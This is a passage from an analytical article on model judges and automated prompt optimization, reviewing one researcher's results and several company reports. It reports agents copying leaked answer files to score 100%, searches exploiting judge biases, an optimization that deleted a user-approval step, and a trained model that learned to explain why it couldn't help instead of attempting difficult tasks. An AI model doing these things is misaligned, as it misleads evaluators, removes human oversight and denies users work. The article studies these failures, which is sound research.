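- A backend service requested memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would crash it under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1.
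- An interface component opened subscriptions and never closed them. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.
- A library had production passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive.

In the third case the judge described the construct but counted it as a strength, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped. These ratings always err in the same direction, so a search can exploit them. But Wahi reports no loop that wrote code to raise this judge's ratings, and nobody is known to have exploited these errors.

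In a contract suite, the judge gave too much weight to a minor error. One clause contained an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, as well as a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. An optimizer that learned from this verdict would have tried to make the agent give punctuation more weight.

### Attempts to repair the judge

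Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring the code judge's ratings closer to the reference labels. The table gives the number of directories, out of 54, on which the two matched exactly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions against leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
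| 3 | Score limits for backend memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its explanation before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but cannot justify a score it has not yet written.

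The gain is five directories over round 5 but only three over the original rubric, which is weak evidence for a general rule. The labels weaken it further because senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to agree with them labeled the other 39, so most of the table measures how well one model agrees with another.

Tuning on a small set also made the judge look better than it was. The same prompt matched the labels on 12 directories in a subset of 15 (80%), which leaves 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). If this was the subset the engineers rated, part of the gap may come from the change of labeler.

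An earlier version of this loop had a worse failure. The optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded every rating as a 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder prompt before a person caught the mistake.

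### Rules that outrank the judge

Wahi's remedy is to surround the judge with checks that no model can overrule. One model diagnoses the failed cases and another drafts an edit. A program then rejects the draft if it:

- changes more than two instructions, or five when the prompt needs restructuring;
- adds more than one example;
- tells the task model to read files, browse or run commands;
- breaks the prompt's format or changes what the task model has to return.

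The reviewer model grades the text of the edit only after the program has checked it, and its approval cannot overturn a rejection by the program. The agent then reruns the training cases, and the edit stays only if the pass rate has not fallen.

In about fifty rounds of optimization, these gates stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them were edits that the reviewer model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer model's judgment was therefore a poor predictor of an edit's effect.

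None of the 13 was the vocabulary preamble, and the gates look badly suited to catching it. An instruction to open with certain terms could count as one edit, contain no example and leave the format intact. The reviewer model checks whether a rule would still be right for unseen cases, and an instruction to use the standard names of contract defects could pass that test too. The judge's pass rate would then rise when the cases ran again, and the edit would stay. The pass rate depends on human reviewers' decisions for yes-or-no outputs, but it depends on the model judge for explanations and free-form edits, where the judge's preferences matter most.

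One case in the 47-case suite mistakenly required the agent to flag a period as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Some agents passed it because they had found files of earlier results on the computer and copied the expected answers. They scored 100%, compared with 68.1% after the files and the agents' tools were removed. As a further safeguard, Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and investigates any perfect score. These cases detect leaked answers but have no bearing on style.

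Other companies have limited edits to keep prompts from memorizing examples. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, ran GEPA on a classifier with labeled examples. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) reports that going from 50 examples to 500 made the prompt 75% longer and performance 2% worse. Capping prompts at 1,500 characters shortened them from over 5,000 characters to about 1,000 and lowered performance by 0.8%. At Dropbox, *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) reports that the search copied usernames and keywords from its examples into the prompt of a judge that rates search results, and sometimes changed the judge's rating scale. For its most important judge, Dropbox let the optimizer choose only from a list of one-line rules distilled from people's explanations. Both companies scored prompts against labels, so their results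 are evidence about memorization but don't show whether a cap stops a search from exploiting the preferences of a model that scores the prompts.

### The held-out cases

Wahi held out some cases from the optimizer when a suite was large enough. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as the only result that supports a claim about new cases, and thinks the similarity of the two gains is unlikely to be a coincidence.

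The gains are 9 of 81 cases and 2 of 19 cases. A rerun can move a result by one case even when the prompt hasn't changed, so a gain of two cases is weak evidence that the improvement carries over. It is compatible with a real gain of zero or of 20 percentage points.

A model judge scored the free-form contract edits in both sets, so even a large held-out set would have been evidence only against memorization and luck, not against judge-pleasing.

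Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including every suite that scores explanations separately, had no held-out set. The system and its documents are private, so nobody else can repeat the measurements, and Wahi left the overall gains from optimization to another paper. The failures came up during other work, so they show that a commercial search can find words that a judge scores highly, but not how often this happens.

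### What the tests leave out

Several other companies found that a search removes whatever the score doesn't measure. Listen Labs, which runs interviews with an AI interviewer, used a coding agent to raise a model judge's pass rate for an assistant that analyzes the results. *Autoresearch At Listen* reports that the search almost eliminated some real faults, such as quoting raw numbers instead of references that update with new data. But the agent treated instructions for untested features, such as a rarely used type of chart, as clutter to cut from the prompt. Many of the failures the judge reported were also its own mistakes, and people had to correct the judge by hand.

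A score without a judge has the same gap. Langfuse, which makes tools for managing prompts, let a search rewrite the instructions that an AI agent follows when it moves a customer's prompts into Langfuse's system. Code checks supplied most of the score, with a bonus for taking fewer steps. *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) reports that the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824 in 14 experiments. The largest single improvement came from deleting the step in which the user approves the plan, because the test setup had no user to approve it. The search also dropped two features that none of the six test projects used. The team kept a few changes, including a useful warning about syntax, and discarded the rest.

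This is a reason to trust mechanical checks less than Wahi does. Vocabulary doesn't sway a program, but an optimizer that maximizes a programmed score will still exploit what the program fails to measure. Wahi's checks avoid some of this because they can only reject an edit, so the optimizer gains nothing by passing them by a wide margin.

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that a model trained against both judges and programmed checks learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. Liu and colleagues saw the same behavior in their training experiments, so it occurs in both research and commercial use. Shopify improved both the checks and the judges, and the judges' average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

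### Large gains without a second opinion

At Harvey, a legal software company, a coding agent read a judge's comments on 12 legal tasks and rebuilt the tools and instructions of the agent doing the work. The average score rose from 40.8% to 87.7%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026). Five tasks had started at 2 to 7%, and some of the added tools converted files to the required type, so part of the gain may come simply from delivering a usable document. The article describes no test on other tasks and no lawyer's assessment of the results. Harvey calls the experiment small-scale.

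DoorDash's grocery assistant had a more careful scoring system. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first used GEPA to tune the judge, raising its agreement with human reviewers from 84.1% to 91.4%. The team then used that judge to optimize the prompts of the assistant's several agents. On 238 held-out conversations, optimizing all the prompts together gave a pass rate of 84.7%, against 77.1% for optimizing each one separately. Both figures are for optimized prompts, so they don't show the gain over the original ones, and no customers or human reviewers rated the results.

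The rubric, however, assigns only one of its 100 points to tone. Half of the points depend on the shopping itself, such as whether the cart contains everything the customer asked for, so a search would gain far more from filling the cart correctly than from sounding pleasant.

### Checks by people and customers

Netflix uses a judge in a loop that revises finished text, and people stay involved while it runs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes short messages that tell members why a title might suit them. If the judge rejects a message, the judge's reason goes back to the model that wrote it, which gets up to three more tries. Over 75% of messages eventually pass.

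Letting a model retry makes it more likely that the judge will accept a bad message. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad messages and its mistakes are independent, a model that writes only bad messages has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of getting at least one accepted in four attempts. To guard against this kind of problem, Netflix has people rate about 300 messages a week and retunes the judge when its agreement with them drops. A five-week trial on tens of millions of members found that the messages led people to watch more titles that were new to them. The comparison group saw no messages, so the trial doesn't show how much of the increase came from the judge's revisions and how much from having any message at all.

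Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has the best evidence that a judge's score can track customer ratings. Its staff write the prompts for its support agents, and judges tuned to analysts' labels screen each version before customers see it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer of the judges' checks got better customer ratings. The two with the largest improvements cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised the rating by about 37 points, while a version with almost no improvement on the checks gained almost nothing in ratings.

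These versions differed in much more than wording. The original could only search help pages or pass the customer to a person, while later ones could track a card and order a replacement. A judge that can detect improvements of that size may still be unreliable for comparing two prompts in a search, where the differences are small. In one comparison, a version built on GPT-5 scored lower than a GPT-4.1 version on the judge's conciseness test but did better with customers.
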